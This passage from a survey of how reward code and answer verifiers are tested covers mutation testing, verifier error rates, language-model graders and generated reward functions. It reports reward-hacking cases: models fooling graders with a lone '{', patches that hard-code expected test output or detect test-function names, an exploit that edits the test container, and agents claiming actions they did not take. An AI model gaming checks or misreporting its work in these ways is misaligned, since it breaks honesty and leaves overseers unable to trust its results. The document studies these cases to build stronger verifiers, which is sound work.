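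Very little of this work concerns reward code. RLMutation's environment mutations corrupt the reward on its way to the agent, and two of its agent mutations change how the training program adds up rewards, but none of these edits the reward function. Three of the 15 mutations in μPRL belong to its reward group, but the tool includes only the one that changes the discount factor. Thomas and colleagues left out the other two, one that makes the reward sparse and one that changes its scale. They explain that some mutations, such as making the reward sparse, need separate code for every environment. On the Humanoid with SAC, every discount-factor mutant that could be killed was trivially bad, so the mutation contributed nothing to the score there.

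That is a good reason for a general tool to skip reward mutations, but a weak one for a team with a single robot, because the six Humanoid mutants above take a few minutes to write by hand.

### Do high scores go with finding real bugs?

The evidence here comes from ordinary software, where researchers have thousands of recorded bugs and can check what the tests would have caught.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali et al., 2014) examined 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. Of these bugs, 73% were coupled to mutants, meaning roughly that a test that exposes the bug also kills mutants the earlier tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among mutants.

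In a later study at Google, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues reconstructed 1,502 high-priority bugs and found nearly the same proportion. For 70% of the bugs, mutation testing would have shown the programmer a surviving mutant in the change that introduced the bug, and the test that later accompanied the fix would have killed that mutant. They inspected 50 of the remaining bugs by hand. A better set of mutations might have helped in 27 cases, but no obvious mutation existed for the other 23, often because the fault was in a configuration or a higher-level specification.

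Several reward bugs would fall into that last group. The MuJoCo upgrade made contact forces read zero without any change to the reward function, and the error that exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's reward code was in the code's input. Mutating the reward formula would not have produced either fault. Google's tool uses five kinds of mutation, such as swapping arithmetic operators, swapping comparisons and deleting blocks of code. These could produce the Humanoid's flipped sign and the changed height range, but none of them replaces one weight with another or swaps two lines, as in AntMaze. A team that mutates reward code should add both of these mutations.

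Coupling shows that mutants can point to useful tests, but a set of tests with a higher score doesn't necessarily find more bugs, because larger sets tend to both score higher and find more bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, compared sets of the same size and found only a weak correlation between the score and the detection of real faults in C and Java programs. This is partly because fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. Still, the sets with the highest scores found significantly more faults than random sets of the same size.

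Researchers disagree about whether to hold test set size constant. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size*, describe substantial confusion about whether and how to do it. People normally raise a mutation score by writing more tests, so comparing test sets of equal size removes much of the benefit they would get in practice. But it is the right comparison for someone limited to a fixed number of tests.

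The 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the answer also depends on whether the test sets being compared come from different writers or the same one. They had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for Java methods with known bugs. Some tests were written from the faulty code and some from the corrected code, and only the latter were given mutation scores. Some models ran in two modes, which made 13 settings. Across these settings, the average mutation score correlated strongly with the share of real bugs found (0.86), and the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.83 when every set had the same number of tests. Among sets written by the same model, the correlation was weak. Thirteen points is a small sample, and a variant of the score showed no clear relationship in most comparisons. The pattern is still plausible, because a crude measure can pick up the large differences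 between good and bad test writers but often misses the smaller differences between two sets by the same writer.

A team improving its own reward tests is closer to the second situation. If its tests go from catching 60% of the Humanoid's mutants to catching 80%, the team learns little about how many unknown bugs they would now catch. The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the percentage, because each one is a specific error the tests would miss.

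Google's mutation testing system shows programmers a few surviving mutants during code review, at most one per line and seven per file, and doesn't compute a score for them. One per line is usually enough, since in over 90% of lines with several mutants the tests killed either all of them or none. Petrović and colleagues found that the more often programmers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and that fewer new mutants then survived. The comparison wasn't randomized, but programmers didn't increase their testing in this way for files where they saw only coverage results.

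### Mutants written by language models

Fixed rules produce generic errors, but a language model can read a description of a past bug and plant a similar one elsewhere. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system Meta used to put this into practice in late 2024. The first model call inserts a privacy bug that resembles an earlier one. If the existing tests all pass on the mutant, a second call judges whether it behaves differently from the original, and a third writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

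From 10,795 Android classes, ACH generated 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. It classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent and wrote 571 new tests. Almost half of those tests (277) ran no additional lines of code, so a tool that measured only coverage would have rejected them. Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36% relevant to privacy, the intended target, so many of the tests were useful for other reasons.

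Equivalent mutants were common, and a quarter of the mutants were trivially identical to the original code. They mattered less than they would for a mutation score, where someone must decide which mutants to count in the denominator. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) explains that ACH avoids this decision by keeping a test only if it kills its mutant, so an equivalent mutant only wastes some computing time.

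The same approach should suit reward code, where past bugs are few but well described. A team could give a model the changelog entry for AntMaze and ask for similar mistakes in its own environments. These would include the reordered lines that fixed rules miss. Meta's results are for app code, so how well this would work for reward code is a guess.

Researchers have also extended mutation testing to agents built from language models. *AgentAssay* (2026) mutates an agent's prompt, tools, underlying model or context, one at a time. Replacing "Summarize the document" with "Condense the document" should barely change the agent's behavior, so a good set of tests should not give the same result for it as for a real change of instructions. This method evaluates the tests of a finished agent and does not mutate the reward.

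*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) makes mutation testing part of a coding agent's reward. The agent fixes a bug and writes a test for the fix, a second model creates mutants by planting errors in the fixed code, and the agent earns credit for the mutants its test catches. In one example, the second model made eight mutants of an eleven-line fix. A test that checked only that the reported input no longer crashed caught at most one of them, so the agent received almost no credit. Training with model-written mutants beat training with rule-based mutants alone by 2.6, 6.7 and 6.1 points on the paper's three measures.

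An equivalent mutant can do harm here, unlike at Meta. If the second model plants an "error" that doesn't change the program's behavior, a correct test can't catch it and loses credit, while a bad test that rejects correct code might get the credit instead. Partly for this reason, the paper requires every mutant to change the program's behavior, and the code that enforces this rule is also reward code.

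## How are the programs that grade language models tested?

The Humanoid's reward function gets its input from a simulator, but a verifier gets its input from the model it grades. The model can write anything, including text that triggers a bug in the verifier. If that text earns a reward, training makes the model write it more often.

### From text to reward

A verifier for mathematics extracts the answer from the model's text, parses it, compares it with a reference answer and assigns a reward. For example, if the reference is 1/2 and the model ends a page of reasoning with "so the answer is 0.5", the verifier has to find "0.5" among all the other numbers on the page, convert it to a value, determine that it equals 1/2 and return a reward of 1.

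Public verifiers find the answer in different ways. The reward code that PyTorch provides for MATH, a collection of competition problems, reads the text between a pair of answer tags. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* keeps only the last 300 characters of the response. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in one standard test set is 159 characters. This saves time, but a model that gives the right answer and then adds 400 characters of commentary gets no credit, because the answer has been cut off.

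A tool call is a request that a model writes for another program, usually in JSON, a text format with named fields:

```
{"tool": "schedule_event", "title": "Dentist", "date": "2026-12-10"}
```

The verifier extracts this object, parses it into fields, and compares the tool's name and arguments with the expected call. *PluginEval* (2026), a benchmark of such calls, requires the names to match exactly, then has a language model judge whether the arguments mean the same thing. Even parsing can cause errors. If the model writes the date field twice, with two different dates, Python's standard parser keeps the last one without warning. A calendar program that keeps the first would book a different day from the one the verifier approved.

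For a programming exercise, the verifier extracts the program and runs it on tests, usually in a separate process with a time limit. It then reads the results and gives a reward if every test passed. The table lists a typical error for each step.

| Step | Math answer | Tool call | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| extract | takes the first number in the text | accepts a call buried in other text | cuts off the last lines |
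| parse | fails on a final period | keeps one of two conflicting fields | counts a skipped test as a pass |
| compare or run | accepts a number that is merely close | checks that fields exist but not their values | runs only tests that the model has seen |
| pay | pays nothing if the parser crashes | pays although the agent also deleted other records | trusts a report that the program could edit |

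Several of these errors occur in widely used verifiers. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened 267 tasks from public benchmarks and excluded 45 because of confirmed defects. In 35 of those, all from a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, the code that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving a single task. It worked because the official verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent's patch could modify, and relied on the output. An agent's account of its work is even easier to fake, since the agent can write that it has canceled a booking without canceling it. Comparing the database before and after the task is safer.

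### Comparing a faulty verifier with a stricter one

One way to find such errors is differential testing, in which testers run the same inputs through two programs that should agree and examine every disagreement. Fuzzing is the automatic generation of awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, by Jaideep Ray, combines the two.

Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one for each of three kinds of output: answers to simple arithmetic, JSON tool calls, and short Python functions, such as one that reverses a string. A generator then altered responses in known ways, so Ray knew whether each one was correct without relying on either verifier. For the sum 7 + 5, an altered response might read "12 is tempting. Final answer: 13". The faulty verifier takes the first number it finds, 12, and rewards the response. The stricter one reads the marked final answer, 13, and rejects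 it.

Ray repeated the test with ten random seeds. The table gives the average share of wrong outputs that each verifier accepted.

| Kind of output | Wrong outputs per run | Faulty verifier | Stricter verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| math answers | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| code | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates do not estimate how often real verifiers err, because Ray planted the bugs and chose alterations that would trigger them. Adding more wrong outputs of a kind that the faulty verifier catches would lower its rate. The stricter verifiers had rates of zero because Ray wrote them to reject these kinds of error.

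The more useful result is which fixes removed the most errors. Ray added the stricter checks one at a time and counted the wrong outputs that still passed:

```
math (of 120):        100 → require a marked final answer   28
                          → reject contradictory answers    28
                          → tighten the numeric tolerance    0

tool calls (of 500):  437 → check the tool's name          374
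                          → check the argument values      187
                          → reject extra fields            124
                          → reject duplicate fields         62
                          → allow nothing but the JSON       0

code (of 100):         55 → ignore printed text             26
                          → add hidden tests                 0
```

Looking for a marked answer made the largest difference for math, and checking the arguments' values did so for tool calls, though both checks seem too obvious to forget. A check that removed nothing may still be worth having, because an earlier one may have caught the same outputs. Ray added a time limit to the code verifier last, when no wrong outputs were left to remove, but without one a program that never finishes could stall the grading.

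Ray then ran two simple optimizers against the math and tool-call verifiers, with access to the reward but not the verifiers' code. One repeatedly kept the highest-reward response templates and altered them. The other, a minimal version of reinforcement learning, gave each template an adjustable weight and raised the weights of templates that received reward. With the faulty verifiers, both ended with an average reward of at least 0.967 out of 1, but the stricter verifiers accepted only 15 to 18% of the same outputs. When the stricter verifiers supplied the reward instead, they accepted 76 to 92% of the final outputs.

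A separate search found a wrong output that earned reward within two attempts in 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. The search was this fast mostly because of the pool of templates it drew from. If three quarters of the pool can fool a verifier, two random draws will include such a template about 94% of the time. Ray didn't train a language model, so the experiment shows that reward feedback can be used to find these bugs, but not how quickly a real model would find them.

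The stricter verifier is also only a proxy for correctness. If both verifiers contain the same mistake, they agree, and comparing them won't expose it. When they disagree, the stricter one may be wrong, for instance because it rejects 0.50 when the reference answer is 1/2. Ray could settle disagreements with the known label of each altered response. A team that replays real model outputs has no such labels, so someone has to read the cases where the verifiers disagree.

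### Why a low false-positive rate is not enough

A program that always returns 0 never pays for a wrong answer. In Ray's main test, every tool call and every program was wrong, so this useless program would have matched the stricter verifiers' perfect scores. (The math test did include 80 correct answers per run, and a small extra test of code included four correct programs, all of which the stricter verifier accepted.)

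Ray also ran generated outputs through three public checkers. Coverage in the table is the share of outputs that a checker could parse.

| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Accepted overall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50% | 90% |
| checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40% | 76% |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | none tested | 0% | 0% |

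jsonschema could not parse any of the outputs, so its perfect result in the first column of the last row gives no information about how well it validates a call. In all ten of its errors, math-verify accepted a response that mentioned the right value in prose without marking it as the final answer. Ray's specification required a marked answer, but accepting these responses might be correct under a looser one.

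Ray warns that a checker can lower its false-positive rate by accepting fewer kinds of answer, but the stricter math checker in this test rejected no correct answers. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, so the drop in acceptance from 50% to 40% came entirely from rejecting ten wrong ones. The 24 outputs that the stricter checker could not parse were also all wrong.

Xin's tests with equivalent answers, described earlier, used a more varied set of correct answers and exposed a weakness in a similar checker, also built on SymPy. It returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers and crashed on the rest. All of its verdicts were right, so it would look flawless if the crashes were left out. In training, however, a crash usually gets a reward of 0, so about one in eight correct answers would get no reward.

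Yin and colleagues found a more extreme case when they had language models write verifiers for tasks in which an agent changes a database or similar state. The verifiers written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but only 23% of the correct solutions. A report on a verifier should therefore give its false-positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, and the share of outputs on which it reaches a verdict.

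### Attacking the tests of real coding tasks

Deployed tests have errors that nobody planted. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for them in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the project's tests are used to judge whether the patch resolves it. For each task, Rajan gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the true fix, and the model proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without resolving the issue.

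One patch that passed made a function return the exact text the test expected, whatever the input. Another searched the call stack for the names of the test functions and applied the required behavior only when it found them.

The model may have written the true fix by accident, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the true fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. In three of the 14 tasks with a passing patch, only the true fix had passed. The other 11, or 22.4% of all 49 tasks, accepted a patch that behaves differently from the true fix. In R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks accepted such a patch.

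The first version of the audit, from June 2026, lacked this check and reported 28.6%. Papers written before the correction use the old results. Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified, and Zhang gives a range of 25 to 28.5% for the two sets of tasks.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the attacker. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. When Rajan hid the true fix from that model, which is closer to the situation of a model in training, the share was 32.0%. An issue can have several valid solutions, so a patch that behaves differently from the true fix is not always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes gives 8.2% for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one. The share of the 49 sets of tests judged faulty therefore ranges from 8% to 58%, and all 49 come from two software projects.

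Ordinary attempts exploit the gaps much less often than deliberate attacks do. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and become training data for an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the true fix on inputs described in the issue, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. In a newer collection, the share judged to be wrong fixes was 2.3%. These shares describe what models happened to write, and a model under strong pressure to pass might come closer to the attacker's results, although Zhang's small models did not learn to exploit weak tests.

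A benchmark's tests can still accept wrong solutions after a large repair effort. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. To get closer to that standard, its developers repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 tasks in the new release and succeeded on 23. One of these tasks asked for a program that rewrites database queries, and a patch that used a lookup table of the 16 tested queries passed.

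### Building stronger tests

The obvious remedy is to turn each successful attack into a new test. The true solution must pass this test, and the wrong one must fail it. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) calls these requirements soundness and discrimination. Without the check on the true solution, a bad test could replace a false positive with a false negative.

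*Code-A1* (2026) automates this by training one model to write programs and another to write tests against them. The second model is given the program, so it can write tests for likely weaknesses. The system first runs each test on the true solution. If the test's expected answer is wrong, the system replaces it with the true solution's answer and keeps the input, which may still be useful.

*EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) revised tests over several rounds based on how candidate programs behaved on them. Training on the resulting exercises raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on four benchmarks by an average of 4.2 points. That gain seems to include the general benefit of training, so it does not measure how much the stronger tests contributed.

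One model can attack the verifier of a command-line task while another repairs the verifier. Rajan cites a project that used such a loop on Terminal-Bench to cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

Attacking a grader tends to reveal shortcuts but can miss a tolerance that is too loose. Rajan therefore tested graders of scientific results by scaling the reference output, adding noise to it, shuffling its rows or replacing values with NaN. This is mutation testing applied to the data instead of the code. Five of the 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong result, and the attacks had not exposed any of these five. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a result whose locations were all NaN.

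### Correct answers that earn nothing

Rule-based checkers for mathematics reject correct answers (false negatives) more often than they accept wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from several models. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time, but on average the checkers recognized only 86% of the correct answers. They can miss that 180 minutes is 3 hours, or that 0.5π is 90 degrees. They recognized a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, one checker recognized fewer than half of the correct answers.

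In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models regrade 226,000 answers that another rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on only one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

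The figure of 38.5% seems far worse than the 14% of correct answers that Huang and colleagues' checkers missed, but the two have different denominators. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct, and a checker accepts 86% of the correct ones and no others:

```
correct answers rejected:           800 × 0.14      = 112
wrong answers rejected:                               200
share of rejections that are wrong: 112/(112 + 200) = 36%
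```

A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers (its false-negative rate) can still be wrong in more than a third of its rejections.

In training, false negatives do more than withhold a reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and four are correct, but the verifier recognizes only two of them. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, adjusts the attempts as follows:

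```
correct and accepted:   (1 − 0.25)/0.433  =  +1.73
correct but rejected:   (0 − 0.25)/0.433  =  −0.58
wrong:                  (0 − 0.25)/0.433  =  −0.58
```

Training makes the rejected correct answers less likely, just as it does the wrong ones. If the verifier rejects every correct attempt, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Early in training, the checker that Xu and colleagues studied found no correct attempt for about 50% of the questions. Regrading lowered this to 35%, so about one question in seven had a correct attempt that the model could not learn from.

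Egashira and colleagues found that models can learn to avoid some false negatives. Models cannot do this if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a certain kind of question.

Both teams corrected false negatives by adding a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this raised the average score after training from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' version raised the score from 51.8 to 54.5 and took 6% more time per step. They also point out that nobody has reported how many wrong answers the added model accepts.

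Tests for code also have false negatives. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another training set. Language models wrote alternative fixes and ran the official tests on them. In 1,091 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected a fix that the models considered valid, and models from two different companies agreed on 963 of these. The count depends on the models' judgment of which alternatives are reasonable, and it doesn't measure how often an ordinary attempt takes the rejected form. For agents that operate a computer, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit in which 15.3% of 150 failing grades were wrong.

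Gupta and Joshi write that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while tests and language-model graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. They add that which error is more common depends on what the checker compares and who built it. SWE-Gym's tests, for example, often check for details of one particular fix, even though the issue doesn't require those details, so they can reject valid solutions and still accept wrong ones.

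### Choosing how strict to be

Some repairs reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. For example, a checker that ignores a final period accepts more correct answers but no more wrong ones. Xin found that four common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten correct answers. Much of the difference came from how they handled spaces and punctuation, so many checkers could probably be improved in this way.

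Beyond that point, a team has to choose. If the reference is 0.333, a numeric tolerance of 0.001 rejects 0.33, which may be a reasonable rounding. A tolerance of 0.01 accepts it but also accepts 0.34. Consider two invented verifiers:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 0% | 30% | 0.70 |
| lenient | 10% | 5% | 0.85 |

J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If the errors are random, the theory by Rad and colleagues suggests that the lenient verifier would usually train a model faster. But if its false positives all come from a phrase that works every time, the model may learn to use the phrase, and the false positive rate will then rise above 10%. Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers recommend a high J, while others give priority to avoiding false positives.

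The advice to avoid false positives seems better whenever the model could trigger them at will, because models can often find a way around false negatives. But a verifier is too strict if it rejects a whole class of correct answers.

The error rates also change as the model learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that works without reference answers. It caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

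### Graders that are themselves language models

Some answers are too varied to grade with rules, so developers use a language model to grade them. Testers can check such a grader by giving it obviously wrong answers. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds, including a lone bracket, gibberish and a confident explanation with no solution. One small mathematics model marked the explanations correct 77.9% of the time. Models that wrote out their reasoning before grading were generally more likely to accept wrong answers than xVerify, a family of graders trained to give a verdict directly. The xVerify graders accepted the main kinds of wrong answer about 1% of the time or less.

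A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers does little to protect it from being exploited. Huang and colleagues trained a grader that recognized more correct answers than the model it started from, then used it to supply the reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the score from an independent grader fell. The model being trained had learned to produce answers such as a single "{" or a long run of nonsense, which could pass the trained grader.

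A grader's prompt may include an instruction to fail empty answers, but no code enforces it. As with learned reward models, the usual fix is more training, which can leave similar weaknesses. In one project that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a grader on the strings that had fooled it, and the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that fooled the retrained graders 9 to 31% of the time.

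The code around the grader is ordinary software, so all the methods for testing reward code apply to it. It has to put the right answer into the prompt and read the verdict correctly. For example, a program that searches the grader's reply for "correct" will also match "incorrect".

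## What changes when a language model writes the reward code or its tests?

Language models write reward functions, sometimes hundreds for a single task. An engineer is unlikely to read them all, so training results and automatic tests have to expose the errors, and a language model may have written those tests too.

### Write, train and revise

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator source code that defines its variables, and writes 16 candidate reward functions. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each. A separate program, the fitness function, then scores the trained agents, for instance by whether an object reached its target. GPT-4 receives the best candidate's code and a log of how each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each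 run has five rounds, and the system does five runs per task, producing 400 reward functions for each task.

The results scored higher on the fitness function than rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. Removing the log of separate terms lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%. Later systems kept the loop but changed how they search. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, keeps a tree of earlier attempts instead of continuing only from the best one.

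### What goes wrong in generated reward code

Crashes are the easiest errors to handle, because the system can discard the code and try again. In *Eureka*, every first batch of 16 reward functions contained at least one that ran. Even if 80% of candidates crashed, all 16 would crash only 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of the time. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a misleading task description may lead to the same error in all 16.

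Crashes become more common as the simulator gets more complicated. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generated rewards for a robot hand that rotates objects, in a simulator with over 70 variables. With Eureka's original prompt, models often made syntax errors or confused the variables' types. Listing every variable with its type greatly reduced these failures. Between 45% and 93% of the functions ran, depending on the model.

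Newer models rarely have this problem. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave three models a complete description of the programming interface. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 had no reward functions rejected. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 29 rejected and 80 accepted. Most of the rejections were for badly formatted replies or forbidden imports.

A wrong scale is harder to notice. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to the reward the model writes, and the bonus may be far too large or too small for that reward. With the original prompt, the best hands Field and colleagues trained managed less than a fifth of a turn per episode. When the models could scale both the bonus and a failure penalty, and also had the list of variables, the best hands managed over five turns.

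Generated rewards can also leave out terms. The best ones for the robot hand used 5 to 12 variables, compared with 66 in the human-written reward. Hands trained with these shorter rewards rotated objects further, but their episodes, which could last up to 30 seconds, ended about three or four seconds sooner. A shorter reward function is easier to read, but someone still has to decide whether the missing terms mattered.

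*SemOPT* (2026), which concerns generated programs for optimization problems, distinguishes code that fails to run from code that runs but solves the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues found the second kind in rewards for MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In one task, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A generated reward gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, or 10 points over 500 steps, while MiniGrid's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. The agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time.

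The code correctly implemented a badly chosen bonus, so this was a specification flaw. The same audit also found implementation bugs, such as code that misread MiniGrid's numbered actions, in which 0 means "turn left". With the complete interface description, none of the accepted functions used an invalid action number or an undocumented variable.

### What selection catches and what it favors

On the key-and-door task, a single generated reward gave an average success rate of 58.3%, with some rewards nearly always working and others nearly always failing. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five random seeds, and estimated that the choice of reward function explained 96% of the variation (interval 66 to 100%). Picking the best candidate helps a lot when rewards differ this much, and choosing the best of three raised success to 92.3%. Revising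 one function up to three times gave 97.6%, but ten seeds are too few to tell whether revising works better than choosing the best of three.

Selection removes only the errors that lower the fitness score. Suppose a team generates 16 rewards for the Humanoid and uses distance walked as the fitness function. Fifteen candidates include the contact cost and one omits it. If stamping lets the robot go slightly faster, the faulty candidate wins and becomes the starting point for the next 16. Missing penalties are especially likely to survive, because penalties usually reduce speed in exchange for something the fitness function doesn't measure.

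*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from running Eureka's loop with GPT-5. The instructions were for a humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. The robot trained on the selected reward threw the package instead, which counted as a success because the package reached the target.

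Their system has GPT-5 score videos of the trained robots on each part of the instructions. In one run, the robot always delivered the package but leaned on it with its torso, so GPT-5 rewrote the code to reward forward movement of the box only if both hands were touching it. Across four humanoid tasks, the system averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka's loop, though its success rate was slightly lower. The scores came from GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, so the system may partly have learned to produce behavior that such models score highly. The thrown package is more convincing evidence because anyone can see the error in the video.

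Reward code for medical treatment has the same problem. In *medR* (2026), reward code written with GPT-5 for treating sepsis scored 0.73 on survival but only 0.50 on competence. *medR* attributes the low competence score to inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

The program that judges the rewards can have bugs too. Wang and colleagues used an automatic warning for reward hacking that went off when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. They applied it to two simulated running robots whose tasks have no definition of success, so the success rate was always zero and the warning went off in every round. In response, the model kept removing useful terms from its reward. On one of the robots, this loop reached a return of 525, compared with 882 from training on the ordinary reward for the same number of episodes.

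### Models that look for bugs

A model can also test code that someone else wrote. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.1 to search 100 Python packages for bugs. Each agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties that the code was supposed to satisfy, wrote tests for them in Hypothesis and investigated the failures. One property was that a random-number function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, should never return a negative value. The function sometimes did, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

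The agents wrote 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports that a model had given the top score, 18 were valid.

Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug, which may be too low because they drew the 50 reports from the top 80% as ranked by a model. If none of the bottom 20% were valid, the cost would be about $12. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time. Finding a bug this way is still cheap compared with a training run on a faulty reward.

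The agents could not tell a bug from an unusual design. One reported that a function for the date of Easter returned days other than Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended because the function supports different calendars. Such disputes would be common with reward code. For example, the page for version 5 of the Humanoid contains a mistaken formula, which could lead an agent to report a bug in correct code.

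Rajan cites a 2026 audit of environments that train language models, in which agents attacked 1,968 command-line tasks and found that 323, about one in six, were exploitable. Models are unreliable at writing complete tests. In another study Rajan cites, only 9.21% of model-written test suites accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training across many environments, calls the policy "the most thorough auditor" because many kinds of defect were first found in training episodes rather than in code review. In some cases, graders returned zero when they failed to grade an answer. Training treats that zero as a real score, so if a grader breaks on very long answers, the model learns to avoid long answers, including correct ones.

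### The same misreading twice

Suppose a model copies the clamping mistake from the version 5 page into its Humanoid code. When asked for a test, it calculates the expected reward from the same incorrect formula. The code returns that number, so the test passes despite the mistake.

The chance of such an error getting through is

P(code is wrong) × P(tests contain the same mistake, given that the code is wrong)

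If a model misreads a sentence 10% of the time when writing the code, and the tests independently contain the same mistake 10% of the time, the tests will miss a bug in 1% of cases. If the tests repeat the mistake in 80% of the cases where the code is wrong, they will miss a bug in 8% of all cases.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's faulty code influences the tests it then writes. They had five models solve programming exercises and kept wrong solutions that were hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the exercise. Tests written in the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new one.

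Models that saw the code still caught about 13 percentage points fewer faults than models that saw only the exercise, even when they reasoned step by step or checked their own tests afterward. With one model, self-checking produced nearly twice as many tests and still did worse. The tests based on the exercise alone often triggered fewer faults, meaning that fewer of them made the faulty program give a wrong answer, but they caught more because their expected answers were right more often.

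*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found a similar pattern with real bugs, using 318 faulty Java methods and the developers' corrected versions. When models wrote tests from the faulty version, 3.84% of the tests passed on that version and failed on the corrected one, compared with 0.46% when they wrote from the corrected version. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen also varied what the models could see. The table gives the average number of methods whose bug at least one test caught.

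| What the model saw | Bugs caught, of 318 |
|---|---|
| faulty code | 45 |
| faulty code and a description written from it | 52 |
| neither, only the surrounding class | 55 |
| the description alone | 73 |

Showing the faulty code was worse than showing nothing in its place. The description helped even though a model wrote it from the faulty code, probably because the prompt asked for the method's intended purpose and warned that the code might be wrong.

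### Making the tests more independent

The easiest remedy is to write the tests from the specification in a new conversation, without the code. This helps even when the specification is poor. When Konstantinou and colleagues made the exercises they used as specifications vaguer, tests written from them still caught over 10 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. Hiding the code isn't enough, though, because tests written from the original exercises still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had selected difficult faults, so this doesn't mean that the models misread three quarters of the exercises.

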